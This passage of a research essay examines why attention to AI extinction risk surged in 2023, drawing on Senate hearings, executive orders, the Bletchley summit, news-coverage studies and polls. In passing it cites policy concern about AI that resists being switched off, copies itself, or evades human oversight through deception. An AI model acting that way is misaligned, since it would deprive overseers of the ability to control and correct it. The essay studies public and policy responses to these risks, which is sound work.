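The senators said much more about their failure to regulate social media, and several had proposals ready. Amy Klobuchar thanked Marcus for making the case for her bill to help news organisations bargain with Google and Facebook. She wanted the committee to take it up again in June. Peter Welch planned to reintroduce a bill from the previous year to create a commission to regulate digital companies. Blumenthal recalled that about 15 years earlier he had wanted to abolish Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. "What's old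 is new again," he said. In Kingdon's terms, these proposals were already in the policy stream.

Extinction was more prominent in the hearing on 25 July. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the hearing, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal said the witnesses' testimony described dangers including "potentially even human extinction", and he called for research into countermeasures against AI that resists being switched off. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified about losing control of machines more capable than people. Russell compared Alan Turing's 1951 warning that machines would take control to an email from approaching aliens, to which humanity had sent an out-of-office reply. In *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing*, an observer on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the discussion dwelt on existential risk "a surprising amount".

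Other concerns still shaped much of the hearing. Hawley said his priorities were workers, children, consumers and national security, and his nightmare was a few corporations controlling AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic mentioned long-term threats to humanity, but used his opening statement to warn that AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks within two or three years. Blumenthal asked first about the 2024 election, because elections focus Congress's attention more than anything else does. He and Hawley had already introduced a bill to deny AI companies Section 230 protection.

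The change between May and July is evidence against a purely political explanation. The extinction statement had appeared in between, and Blumenthal noted that "many more than just the three of you" had mentioned an existential threat. He was treating the number of experts as a reason for concern, as people do in an informational cascade. He also said that people in Connecticut and around the country kept telling him AI was "scary". The different witnesses explain part of the change, but the senators had chosen them. The May panel included an IBM executive who wanted to regulate particular uses of AI, while Bengio and Russell, who testified in July, had signed both the letter and the statement.

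### How much of each measure concerned extinction

The measures that followed all left room for the fear of losing control of AI, but gave most of their space to other things.

| Measure | Extinction or loss of control | Other concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Company commitments, July 2023 | Tests of whether models can copy themselves; no mention of extinction | Weapons, hacking, bias, privacy, labels on AI content |
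| Senate forums, September to December 2023 | One forum out of nine, on "doomsday scenarios" | Innovation, jobs, elections, copyright, privacy, national security |
| US executive order, October 2023 | One of three examples in a definition | Fraud, bias, jobs, competition, national security |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "Catastrophic" harm and "issues of control"; no mention of extinction | Cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation, fairness |

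Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on 21 July. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) applies the commitments to models more powerful than any then released, including GPT-4. The pause letter had called for companies to stop at almost the same threshold, whereas the commitments let them continue if they tested their models for dangers and reported the results. Blumenthal called the promises "unspecific and unenforceable" four days later.

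Some of the groundwork predated the surge. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) notes that the commitments came six months after the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, published a framework for managing AI risks. Congress had ordered that framework in a law enacted in January 2021.

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, promised a series of "AI Insight Forums" where senators would hear from experts. Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* lists ten planned topics, and Fortune (2023) reports that the series ended after nine sessions. The eighth forum, on 6 December, covered doomsday scenarios. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) recalled the pause letter and spoke of "a great deal of public concern". But he said that most uses of AI were not as inherently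 dangerous as nuclear power or bioengineering. The extinction statement, by contrast, had ranked the danger from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

Participants in the Senate's AI Insight Forum disagreed. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, argued that people should expect to lose control of very capable AI, while Omaar, in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, warned senators about "grandiose, uncertain claims". According to the Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence*, Schumer told reporters that the panellists had been calmer than many of the experts who had spoken out. The forum that afternoon was on national security, which he placed among AI's "most critical and urgent" areas in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Today's Bipartisan AI Insight Forums*. The series included more than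 150 experts, by the Senate AI Working Group's count, and led to a policy roadmap but not directly to a law.

President Biden's executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) opens by warning of fraud, discrimination, disinformation, harm to workers, weaker competition and threats to national security. The order mentions loss of control in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model", a large general-purpose model that could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. Its three examples of such dangers are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception.

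The order required developers to tell the government about any model whose training took more than 10^26 calculations and to share the results of safety tests, including tests for self-replication. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 calculations a second had to report that too. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 calculations in about 12 days.

The pause letter had asked governments to track large pools of computing power, and Altman had told the Senate that the amount of computing was the easiest way to decide which models needed a licence. The order's computing limits therefore gave people who feared extinction a measure they wanted. The same section also used computing limits to look for foreign hackers, under a national emergency that President Obama had declared in 2015, so officials could support the limits without sharing that fear.

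The countries at the UK's summit came closest to endorsing the warning. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and traced some of the risk to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes the meeting's purpose as finding next steps for the safe development of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models. One of the four discussions of risk on the first day was about losing control of them. But in the declaration, the countries were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they discussed bias and privacy separately. The declaration does not require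 any country to pass a law.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union as tests

On 29 March 2023, the day the pause letter became news, the UK government published a white paper called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It proposed no new regulator and asked existing ones to apply five broad principles. Ten weeks later, on 7 June, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that the UK would host a summit on AI safety.

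Ministers may have come to believe the warnings. Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May, and the extinction statement appeared eight days before he announced the summit. He also had political reasons to act. A summit needed no legislation, and it gave Britain, which had left the EU, a leading role in a field where Brussels and Washington were already writing rules.

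Domestic policy helps distinguish these explanations. If ministers had concluded that AI might kill everyone, they would probably have abandoned light-touch regulation, but they kept it. The Bletchley Declaration even recommends that countries consider "a pro-innovation and proportionate governance and regulatory approach", which echoes the title of the March white paper. But the government also spent public money on a new institute to test advanced models, so the summit was more than symbolic. Ministers most likely took the danger somewhat more seriously than before and chose a response that carried little political risk.

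The surge cannot explain why EU lawmakers took up AI, because the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release. The draft sorted uses of AI by risk, banned a few, and set strict conditions for others, such as choosing job applicants. By May 2023, American senators saw the draft as competition. Senator Blumenthal told the first hearing that Europe was ahead on social media and that the United States needed to lead.

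The surge can better explain a later addition. During 2023 the negotiators wrote separate duties for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Lawmakers added a new concern to a bill they were already negotiating, as Kingdon's theory would suggest. If ChatGPT had appeared after they finished, they would have needed a new bill or an amendment.

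Kingdon's theory is hard to refute because researchers usually identify a policy window only after a measure has passed. In 2023 Congress had a problem to address, many proposals and willing members of both parties, yet it passed no general law on AI. The theory is consistent with that too, since most windows close unused.

A stricter test is whether most of the measures had been proposed before the surge. Many had, including the AI Act, changes to Section 230 and the federal risk framework. The main new measures were reporting requirements for very large models, tests for self-replication, the institutes and the summit. These were also the measures most closely related to the fear of extinction, and they are hard to explain unless some officials took that fear seriously or thought that others did. A political opening therefore explains much of what governments did in 2023, but not why loss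 of control was on the agenda.

### What survived to 2026

If punctuated equilibrium is right, a burst of attention should leave lasting institutions. New agencies acquire staff, budgets and allies, and politicians tend to leave them alone after turning to other subjects. A fragile cascade should leave few lasting institutions, because support for them would disappear along with the fear.

Biden's order lasted less than 15 months. President Trump revoked it through Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, a copy of part of the US Code. It was the 59th entry, subsection 2(ggg), in a list of measures that Trump cancelled together. A second order, in the Federal Register (2025), told officials to review everything their agencies had done under Biden's order.

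The order proved easy to remove after an election changed the politics stream. The new president revoked it on his first day, along with much of his predecessor's work. A cascade is fragile because new information can overturn it, but no discovery about AI prompted this revocation.

Most of the institutes and summits outlasted the surge, but "safety" disappeared from their names. The United States announced its AI Safety Institute at Bletchley, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023). In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and was still publishing tests of new models in December 2026. The summits continued, but France called its 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and India called its 2026 meeting the AI Impact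 Summit. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

The American government became active again in 2026. A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give officials access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) considered whether this amounted to licensing in practice. In October Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force". The same administration had revoked Biden's order, so these measures look more like the product of a new political opening than a legacy of 2023.

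Lasting institutions are also weaker evidence against a cascade than they first appear, because a law can outlast the fear that helped to pass it. The scare at Love Canal, Kuran and Sunstein's main example of an availability cascade, helped to produce Superfund, a federal programme for cleaning up toxic waste that began in 1980 and still exists. The survival of the UK institute and the AI Act fits punctuated equilibrium, but a cascade could still have helped to create them.

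### What should follow if politics drove the response

If political openings drove the response, official activity should have depended on elections, scheduled meetings and the state of existing bills as well as on the news. Governments with proposals ready should also have acted sooner and more forcefully than those without them. The view does not predict whether a model release or a famous signature should have attracted more public attention, since either could create an opening.

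This view does little to settle whether people learned their fear from ChatGPT or from the news, because officials would respond to what they think voters want in either case. Hearings and summits also make news, so some public concern should have followed official action. A poll taken after a hearing therefore cannot by itself show that public concern caused the hearing.

Public concern and policy should also last for different lengths of time. Once the public and politicians turn to other subjects, new measures should become harder to pass, while existing ones should continue until someone with the power to end them does so. Neither falling concern nor steady concern without new laws would count against this view.

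If governments acted because a political opening appeared, the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023 should have affected them only where somebody could use it to advance a proposal, and work already under way should have continued. That work broadly did continue. Schumer held his last two forums on 6 December, and the EU's negotiators reached agreement on the AI Act two days later.

Governments can act without opinion converging, because politicians can support the same measure for different reasons. A senator worried about elections and a scientist worried about extinction can both support a licensing agency. Such alliances should weaken if one party adopts the issue as its own.

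This view leaves open whether the shift was justified. Governments may ignore a real danger for years because no political opening appears, or respond to an imaginary one because a bill happens to be ready. The laws and summits of 2023 and the revocation of Biden's order are therefore poor evidence about whether AI could cause extinction.

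## Did model releases or famous signatures raise attention?

Depending on the explanation, attention to extinction should have jumped with the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, with the famous warnings of spring 2023, or, as the social amplification framework also allows, with a troubling event such as the Bing episode.

Several researchers have measured how much people wrote about AI in 2023 and how often they searched for it. ChatGPT clearly set off a huge rise in attention to AI. The evidence on attention to extinction risk is much more limited, but it suggests that this attention rose later, in the spring, and fell back within months.

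### How an event study would separate the causes

An event study estimates what would have happened without an event and compares that with what did happen. Economists often use the method to measure how company news affects share prices. Here, a researcher would use daily article counts from perhaps the two months before an event to predict the counts for the next few weeks, and treat any excess over the prediction as the event's effect.

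A researcher would need to count articles about AI and articles that mention extinction separately. Suppose newspapers publish 1,000 articles a day about AI, of which 20 mention extinction. If a new model doubles both numbers, extinction gets more coverage only because all AI news has increased. If a famous signature instead raises the numbers to 1,200 and 120, the share that mentions extinction rises from 2% to 10%, so the signature has drawn attention to extinction in particular.

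In *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, Paluch (2026) used an event study of 14,752 articles from 14 US publications to compare the trend in tone during the 30 days before and after the releases of GPT-1, GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The overall trend did not change detectably after ChatGPT, although it improved at left-leaning and centrist publications and declined at right-leaning ones. The overall trend worsened significantly only after GPT-3, in May 2020. The pandemic and the protests over George Floyd's murder dominated the news in those weeks, so the change may have had nothing to do with GPT-3, which few people could use.

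Paluch measured the tone of coverage, not its amount or how much of it concerned extinction, and did not test the effect of GPT-4's release or any of the famous warnings. The search required the exact phrase "artificial intelligence", so it missed articles that mentioned ChatGPT without using that phrase.

This method is hard to apply to the spring of 2023 because GPT-4 came out eight days before the date on the pause letter and 15 days before the letter became news on 29 March. If the extra attention to GPT-4 halved every week, about 23% of it remained by then, and the letter's effect should stand out in daily counts. If it halved every 30 days, 71% remained, and much of April's apparent interest in the letter was left over from GPT-4. Monthly counts cannot separate the two events because both fell in March.

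The letter was also partly a response to GPT-4, and might have attracted fewer signatures if the model had disappointed people. So even a precise measurement of the jump in attention on 29 March would not show how much the letter could have raised it without GPT-4.

The effect of the 30 May extinction statement is easier to separate from that of model releases, because no model as prominent as GPT-4 had appeared since March. But the main comparison of news before and after ChatGPT's release ends on 31 May, just a day after the statement and too early to capture the reaction.

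### What the counts show

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares articles mentioning AI from 18 popular free news sites in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) sorts 24,827 English-language articles into ten topics and counts them by week. *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023) reports a search of a news database on 8 June 2023 for items that combined AI with the phrase "existential risk".

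Web searches are harder to count, because Google Trends reports only how popular a term is relative to its peak. *How popular is ChatGPT?* (Stewart, 2023) makes the figures easier to interpret by comparing AI with familiar subjects. Its data end in late February, almost three weeks before GPT-4's release. Statista's *Interest in OpenAI on Google searches from September 2022 to June 2024* covers the later events.

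| Event | What was counted | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Articles mentioning AI, monthly average | From 132 to 842 | Ryazanov and colleagues |
| ChatGPT | US searches for OpenAI, relative index | Up about 15 times by late February | Stewart |
| ChatGPT | Worldwide searches for AI alignment, relative index | No clear jump | Stewart |
| Bing chatbot, February 2023 | Weekly articles on companies' new technology | Peak in the weeks dated 12 and 19 February | Xian and colleagues |
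| GPT-4, 14 March, and the pause letter, 29 March | Weekly searches for OpenAI, relative index | Surge around April | Statista |
| Hinton's departure, 1 May | Weekly articles on regulation and security | Peak in the week dated 7 May | Xian and colleagues |
| Extinction statement, 30 May | News items combining AI and "existential risk" | Over 2,000 since 2005, with no separate figure for the statement | Nerlich |

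The months after ChatGPT's release come closest to testing whether a model release raised attention without famous signatures. Interest in OpenAI rose to about the level of interest in Samsung, while searches for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, remained about as rare as searches for colonising the moon. Alignment searches had roughly quadrupled in two years, but Stewart, judging the graph by eye, could not tell whether ChatGPT had affected them.

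However, "alignment" is a specialist term. Nerlich wrote that when she began her post on AI and existential risk, she knew the word only from car tyres. Google groups related searches, but the group could still miss those by someone who had read a frightening article and wanted to know whether AI would kill everyone.

The February peak supports the amplification framework's prediction about Bing, though not conclusively. Xian and colleagues attribute it to Google's announcement of its chatbot Bard on 6 February and Microsoft's launch of the new Bing the next day. One of the two peak weeks also includes 16 February, when Roose's conversation with Bing's chatbot appeared, whether their dates mark the start or the end of a week. Microsoft's chief technology officer called it one of the most-read stories in the New York Times' history, according to Techdirt's *2023*. But about 12% of the articles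 in the whole collection came from two press-release services, so companies' own announcements may have enlarged the peak.

The May peak in articles on regulation and security looks more like a response to the actions of prominent people than to a product release. Xian and colleagues suggest that it followed a White House meeting with technology executives on 4 May, and Hinton's departure from Google had been in the news since the start of that week. However, the topic also includes phishing attacks and the EU's AI Act, and none of the ten topics is about extinction alone.

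No published count appears to separate the effect of GPT-4's release from that of the pause letter. By one estimate, monthly searches for "AI" rose from 17 million in January 2023 to 42 million in May, a period that includes both. The search index for OpenAI peaked in the week ending 19 November, when the company's board dismissed Altman. People evidently search for a company for many reasons, so these searches are a poor measure of interest in extinction risk.

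Nerlich wrote that discussion of existential risk "explodes" in 2023, after starting to rise around 2017. About 200 of the items she found were in UK newspapers. The extinction statement does not contain the phrase "existential risk", so her search would miss an article that quoted the statement in full but never used that phrase. The choice of search terms could make one warning seem to attract more attention than another.

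Google searches for existential risk from AI rose quickly in the spring of 2023 and had fallen back towards their earlier level by late that year. The available analysis treats the spring as a single period, so it cannot show whether the rise began with GPT-4 or with the letter. Attention to AI in general seems to have lasted longer. *A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT* examined 141,509 news articles in more than 100 languages from the two years after ChatGPT's launch. Coverage began with a burst of interest in the novelty and then settled at a stable level, which was apparently not enough to sustain searches for existential risk.

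Search data can also jump for no obvious reason. In 2025, Google's index for "AI risk" and "AI safety" rose sharply on 5 June, stayed high for eight weeks and dropped back on 2 August. People who looked for a cause found no event that fitted both dates. If a famous scientist had issued a warning on 5 June, researchers could have credited the warning with the entire rise.

### What the extra coverage was about

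Ryazanov and colleagues used a language model to label the semantic frames in 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. A semantic frame is the kind of situation a word evokes. The verb "warn", for example, evokes a situation with a speaker and a danger. Frames related to danger rose from 1.76% of all frames before ChatGPT's launch to 2.19% after it.

This is a small change in emphasis, but the figures imply that the number of sentences about AI rose about sevenfold, so references to danger must have increased roughly ninefold. Most of that increase came from the greater volume of AI news, and only a small part from journalists writing about AI in more alarming terms.

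Two people then read 400 sentences that contained a danger frame, half from before the launch. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. The share describing a very broad or unspecified threat also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% for one reader and from 16% to 30.5% for the other. Journalists increasingly referred to "AI risks" without explaining what they were. Some may have meant extinction, but the readers also found many sentences about specific abuses such as fraud.

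Some details suggest that prominent people influenced the coverage. The share of frames involving a warning tripled, and frames involving leaders and quoted statements also became more common. Public warnings from famous scientists would produce this pattern. But the six months after the launch include Bing, GPT-4, the pause letter and Hinton's departure, so a before-and-after comparison cannot show which of them mattered. The mix of publications also changed, with only about 1% of Fox News articles and 3.5% of MSN articles dating from before the launch. The team also found articles through Google, which may favour recent pages and exaggerate the increase.

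For *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues searched Swedish newspapers for opinion pieces about AI published between 2000 and October 2023, and kept the 74 that were really about the subject. Three researchers divided the articles between them and recorded whether each one's main argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term risk or no risk. Short-term risks were concrete problems such as racial bias in facial recognition, while long-term risks were hypothetical or threatened humanity's existence.

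The number of articles rose sharply from January 2023, with a larger increase in those about short-term risks than in those about long-term ones. Over the whole period, 31 articles were about short-term risks and 11 about long-term ones. One mathematician wrote four of the 11, and no computer scientist wrote any. In their introduction, Bruinsma and colleagues say that much media attention turned to long-term risks after the pause letter, but they did not find that emphasis in Swedish opinion pages. The sample is small, and news reports could have been quite different, since opinion pieces show what contributors wanted to argue and editors agreed to print.

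Studies of other countries also suggest that extinction was a minor part of the coverage. Roe and Perkins, in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, read 671 UK headlines from January to May 2023 and found a mixed and sometimes contradictory picture of AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) reports that existential risks featured in 6.7% of coverage of AI's harms in North America and 9.0% in Europe, while 50.9% of the North American coverage dealt with risks to society. These shares do not show how coverage changed after particular events.

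New models had a similar effect on people who had worried about extinction for years. LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, has been a centre of discussion about AI risk for more than a decade. Researchers compared 884 posts from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's launch. They wrote 32 example sentences about abstract dangers, such as a superintelligence pursuing the wrong goal, and 32 about tangible ones, such as criminals using a chatbot to write malware. A program assigned each post to the group it resembled more closely.

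The share of posts closer to the tangible examples rose from 28.5% to 39.5% after ChatGPT's release. In a stricter analysis that left out posts the program scored as ambiguous, the discussion moved towards tangible risks by 0.41 standard deviations after ChatGPT and 0.29 after GPT-4. The GPT-4 result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded more of the ambiguous posts.

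The program matched human readers on 85% of a test sample of only 40 posts. One of the tangible examples also mentioned ChatGPT by name, so posts written after the launch could match it better just because they discussed the new product. The period after GPT-4 also includes the pause letter and the extinction statement. Still, if releases had directed attention to extinction, the discussion on LessWrong should have become more abstract, but it became less abstract.

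### Did releases and signatures work together?

Releases and signatures may have had different effects. A striking new model could make people curious about AI and ready to believe that it was dangerous, and a famous scientist could then tell them that the danger was extinction. If so, a release alone should increase attention to AI without much changing the share that goes to extinction risk, and a warning alone should reach few people. A warning soon after a release should raise attention to extinction risk by more than the sum of their separate effects.

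The three months after ChatGPT's release fit the first part, since interest in OpenAI soared while interest in alignment did not visibly respond. Earlier years give some support to the second, since the warnings of 2014 never drew coverage on the scale of 2023. Nerlich's chronology of the British press describes *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord, in its entry for 2020 but does not mention GPT-3, also released that year. The book received some coverage but did not set off a surge, and GPT-3 was not yet a product the public could try.

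The claim that a release and a warning reinforce each other remains untested. The 2023 warnings had the support of more AI scientists and a better-organised campaign than the 2014 warnings, so they might have attracted just as much attention if GPT-4 had never appeared. To test the claim, researchers would need to compare equally prominent warnings made with and without a recent release.

Some people connected AI with extinction before the famous signatures appeared. On 18 February, a writer in the Swedish newspaper Göteborgs-Posten accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette and argued that ChatGPT's methods were only a small step from a machine that could threaten humanity. Bruinsma and colleagues use the article as their example of a long-term risk. One article cannot explain a surge, but it shows that a release could prompt this fear without a new list of famous signatories.

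For the general public, the evidence is against the simplest version of the technology explanation, in which a better model is enough to make people think about extinction. The cascade view fits better, because attention to the subject rose during the months when prominent people were speaking out. But the amplification framework also predicts that famous people will attract attention, and it explains the interest in Bing more naturally. None of these counts shows what changed the minds of AI experts, who could have learned something from GPT-4 without searching for "AI alignment" or writing to a newspaper.

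### What better data could settle

The most useful missing figure is the daily share of AI articles that mention extinction, existential risk or loss of control between January and August 2023. Researchers could still calculate it from news databases. The most informative days would be 14 to 28 March, when the public knew about GPT-4 but not about the letter. If the share rose then, GPT-4's release explains much of the increase in attention. If it stayed flat and jumped on 29 March and again on 30 May, the signatures explain much of it. Repeating the calculation for randomly chosen dates would show how often the share jumps without any such event.

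Comparing countries would help to separate the effect of GPT-4 from that of the letter. GPT-4 became available in many countries at once, but newspaper coverage of the letter will have varied between them. If the release mattered most, attention to extinction should have risen by similar amounts wherever the model was available, but if the letter mattered most, attention should have risen more where newspapers covered the letter heavily.

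Researchers would have to compare changes within each country, because newspapers in different countries already emphasized different topics. Xian and colleagues classed 35% of Canadian articles under regulation and security, while the largest topic in India was companies' new technology, at 38%. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) covers 12,385 articles about AI risks from six countries, but nearly two-thirds are American and only 206 are South African, too few for a reliable daily count. The collection in more than 100 languages would be a better starting point.

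Later releases could show how a new model affects attention when no open letter follows it. The best comparisons would be models that improved on their predecessors about as much as GPT-4 did and were just as easy to use. Even these would be imperfect, because many people had already heard the warnings of 2023, and a new model might remind them of those warnings.

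## Did the public learn from using ChatGPT or from the news?

An informational cascade can occur only when people have little evidence of their own. Counts of articles and searches show when attention to extinction rose in 2023, but not whether people formed their views by trying ChatGPT or adopted them from others. Polls and panel studies provide better evidence on this question. Few people had tried ChatGPT when the famous warnings appeared, and those who used AI regularly were about as worried as those who did not. News coverage made people aware of ChatGPT, but there is little sign that it changed their views of how ChatGPT would affect society. Much of the public's fear of AI seems to predate both ChatGPT and the news coverage of it.

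### How many people had used ChatGPT

The polling company YouGov interviewed 1,000 US adults for its *Daily Survey* (2023) between 24 and 27 January, eight weeks after ChatGPT's launch. Of these, 47% had heard of ChatGPT, and 12% of that group had used it, or about 6% of all adults. Three times as many had only seen text it wrote for someone else. People tend to share the most impressive or strangest answers, so this larger group probably saw an unusual selection.

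Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT* (2023) reports that 14% of US adults had used it by 13 to 19 March, the week of GPT-4's release and shortly before the pause letter became news. Pew's *Most Americans haven’t used ChatGPT* (2023) reports that 18% had used it by late July, after the extinction statement. More than four in five adults therefore had not tried ChatGPT when the warnings came out that spring.

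Far more people were worried about AI than had used ChatGPT. Monmouth University (2023) polled 805 US adults by telephone in the last week of January and found that 55% were at least somewhat worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Even if every ChatGPT user was worried, users could account for only about 6 of those 55 percentage points.

Older people were also more worried than younger people but less likely to have used ChatGPT. In Monmouth's poll, 61% of people aged 55 and over were worried, compared with 46% of those under 35. In Pew's July survey, about four in ten adults under 30 who had heard of ChatGPT had used it, compared with 5% of those aged 65 and over. Age groups differ in many other ways, so this does not show that using ChatGPT calms people.

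### Were users more worried than non-users?

The most direct comparison comes from Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023), which surveyed 2,203 US adults online between 3 and 6 April, a few days after the pause letter became news.

| | Used AI at least weekly (355 people) | No use in the past month (1,471 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned about an existential threat to humans | 70% | 60% |
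| Don't know or no opinion | 5% | 17% |
| Concerned, among those with an opinion | 74% | about 72% |
| Had heard "a lot" about artificial general intelligence | 50% | 7% |

The ten-point gap in concern nearly disappears once people without an opinion are left out. Users did sound more certain on a separate question about whether existing AI tools pose an existential threat, with 34% of weekly users answering "yes, definitely", compared with 21% of non-users. But that question had no "don't know" option, so non-users who had no idea had to choose an answer, and many may have avoided the firmest ones.

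Morning Consult's *Most of the Public Believes Artificial Intelligence Tools Can Achieve Singularity* concluded that "more interaction with AI leads to more concern", but the poll cannot show this because weekly users had also heard far more about artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that can do any task a person can. Their concern may have come from what they read. Among everyone who had heard at least something about such machines, or about machines surpassing human intelligence, more than half had not used AI in the past month, yet 71% were concerned, as high a share as among AI users.

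Everyone in the poll had just read that Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and other prominent people wanted a pause. That reminder may have narrowed any difference between users and non-users. The question about use covered any AI application, so some of the users may never have tried ChatGPT.

### What a conversation with ChatGPT can teach

People who use ChatGPT see its fluency and mistakes first-hand, but these reveal little about whether AI could cause extinction. Users could even disagree about how close machines are to matching humans, depending on whether they give more weight to the fluency or the mistakes. Among the users in Pew's March survey, 35% found ChatGPT extremely or very useful, 39% somewhat useful, and the rest not very or not at all useful.

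In the cascade model, evidence this weak means that having tried ChatGPT hardly protects someone from joining a cascade. Suppose a chat session points to the right answer about extinction 52% of the time, while an expert is right 70% of the time. Someone who starts at 50% and has a reassuring session drops to 48%. If she then hears one expert endorse the warning, her estimate rises to 68%, and she sides with the expert against her own experience. She needs only one endorsement to ignore her own signal, whereas Carol needed two in the earlier worked example.

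Using chatbots can also mislead people, because a fluent chatbot can easily seem to have a mind, and that impression is poor evidence that it has one. Morning Consult reported that about two-thirds of weekly users thought existing AI tools could achieve sentience, the ability to perceive and feel, compared with just over a third of people who had not used one.

More recent surveys suggest that regular use raises people's confidence more than their knowledge. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, people judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Daily users averaged 49% correct and the whole sample 48%, while random guessing would average 50%. Yet 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of the whole sample. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that people who scored well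 on a test of knowledge about current AI capabilities were more likely to recognise the risks of advanced AI, while frequent users had views closer to those of people who scored badly.

In the framework of Kasperson and colleagues, direct experience can alarm people or, as with driving, reassure them. A driver could crash on any journey, so each safe one is a little evidence that the risk is low. A pleasant conversation with ChatGPT doesn't test whether people could control a machine much more capable than themselves, so it gives them little reason for calm, though it may still reassure them. The Morning Consult poll shows no sign that it did in April 2023.

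Wider use has not made Americans more comfortable with AI in general. By February 2026, 44% of US adults had used ChatGPT, according to The Next Web (2026). Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that views of AI had become more negative as its use increased, but those views were about topics such as daily life and education, not extinction.

### What Dutch readers took from the news

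In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) looked for a moral panic, a period of intense and mostly negative debate about a supposed threat to society. Their study at the University of Amsterdam followed the same people through most of 2023 and linked each person's answers to what that person's news sources had published.

The researchers recruited 2,216 Dutch adults from a survey company's panel and asked how many days a week they read each newspaper and news site on a list. Four more waves, between January and October, included questions about ChatGPT. After removing careless respondents and people who said they had heard of ChatGPT but later said they hadn't, the researchers had 1,212 respondents in the first of these four waves and 750 in the last.

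The team also collected 2,056 articles that mentioned ChatGPT. A language model labelled each sentence containing the name as negative, neutral or positive towards ChatGPT, and an article's tone was its share of positive sentences minus its share of negative ones. The team measured how powerful an article made ChatGPT seem by how far its tone was from neutral and, separately, by its balance of strong and weak words.

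They then estimated each person's exposure from the coverage in the four weeks before each wave:

Exposure to tone = sum over all outlets of (days read per week × number of ChatGPT articles × average tone)

Suppose someone reads newspaper A five days a week and newspaper B two days a week. A has run ten articles with an average tone of −0.2, and B has run four with an average of +0.5. The score is 5 × 10 × (−0.2) + 2 × 4 × 0.5 = −6, so this person has seen mostly negative coverage. The same calculation without tone gives the amount of coverage, which the team put on a logarithmic scale. In the final models, they entered negative, neutral and positive coverage separately.

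People who read more about ChatGPT heard of it sooner. Among those who had not yet heard of it, the model predicted that 45% of people with low exposure (one standard deviation below average) would hear of it by the next wave, compared with 54% of people with high exposure (one standard deviation above average).

The opinion models predicted each answer from the same person's answer in the previous wave, along with exposure, age, education, use of television and social media, and attitudes to technology. They included the previous answer because pessimists may choose pessimistic newspapers. Neither the tone nor the strength of coverage had a detectable effect. An increase of one standard deviation in negative coverage lowered people's view of ChatGPT's influence by an estimated 0.01 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.08. This rules out a large effect of the kind the study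 measured, but not a small one.

Dubèl and colleagues found no moral panic. Their averages do show a dip in the spring.

| | Jan–Feb | Mar–Apr | Jul–Aug | Sep–Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of ChatGPT | 56% | 73% | 84% | 88% |
| Effect on society (1 = none, 7 = large) | 4.83 | 5.17 | 5.09 | 5.11 |
| Makes society worse (1) or better (7) | 3.58 | 3.32 | 3.54 | 3.59 |

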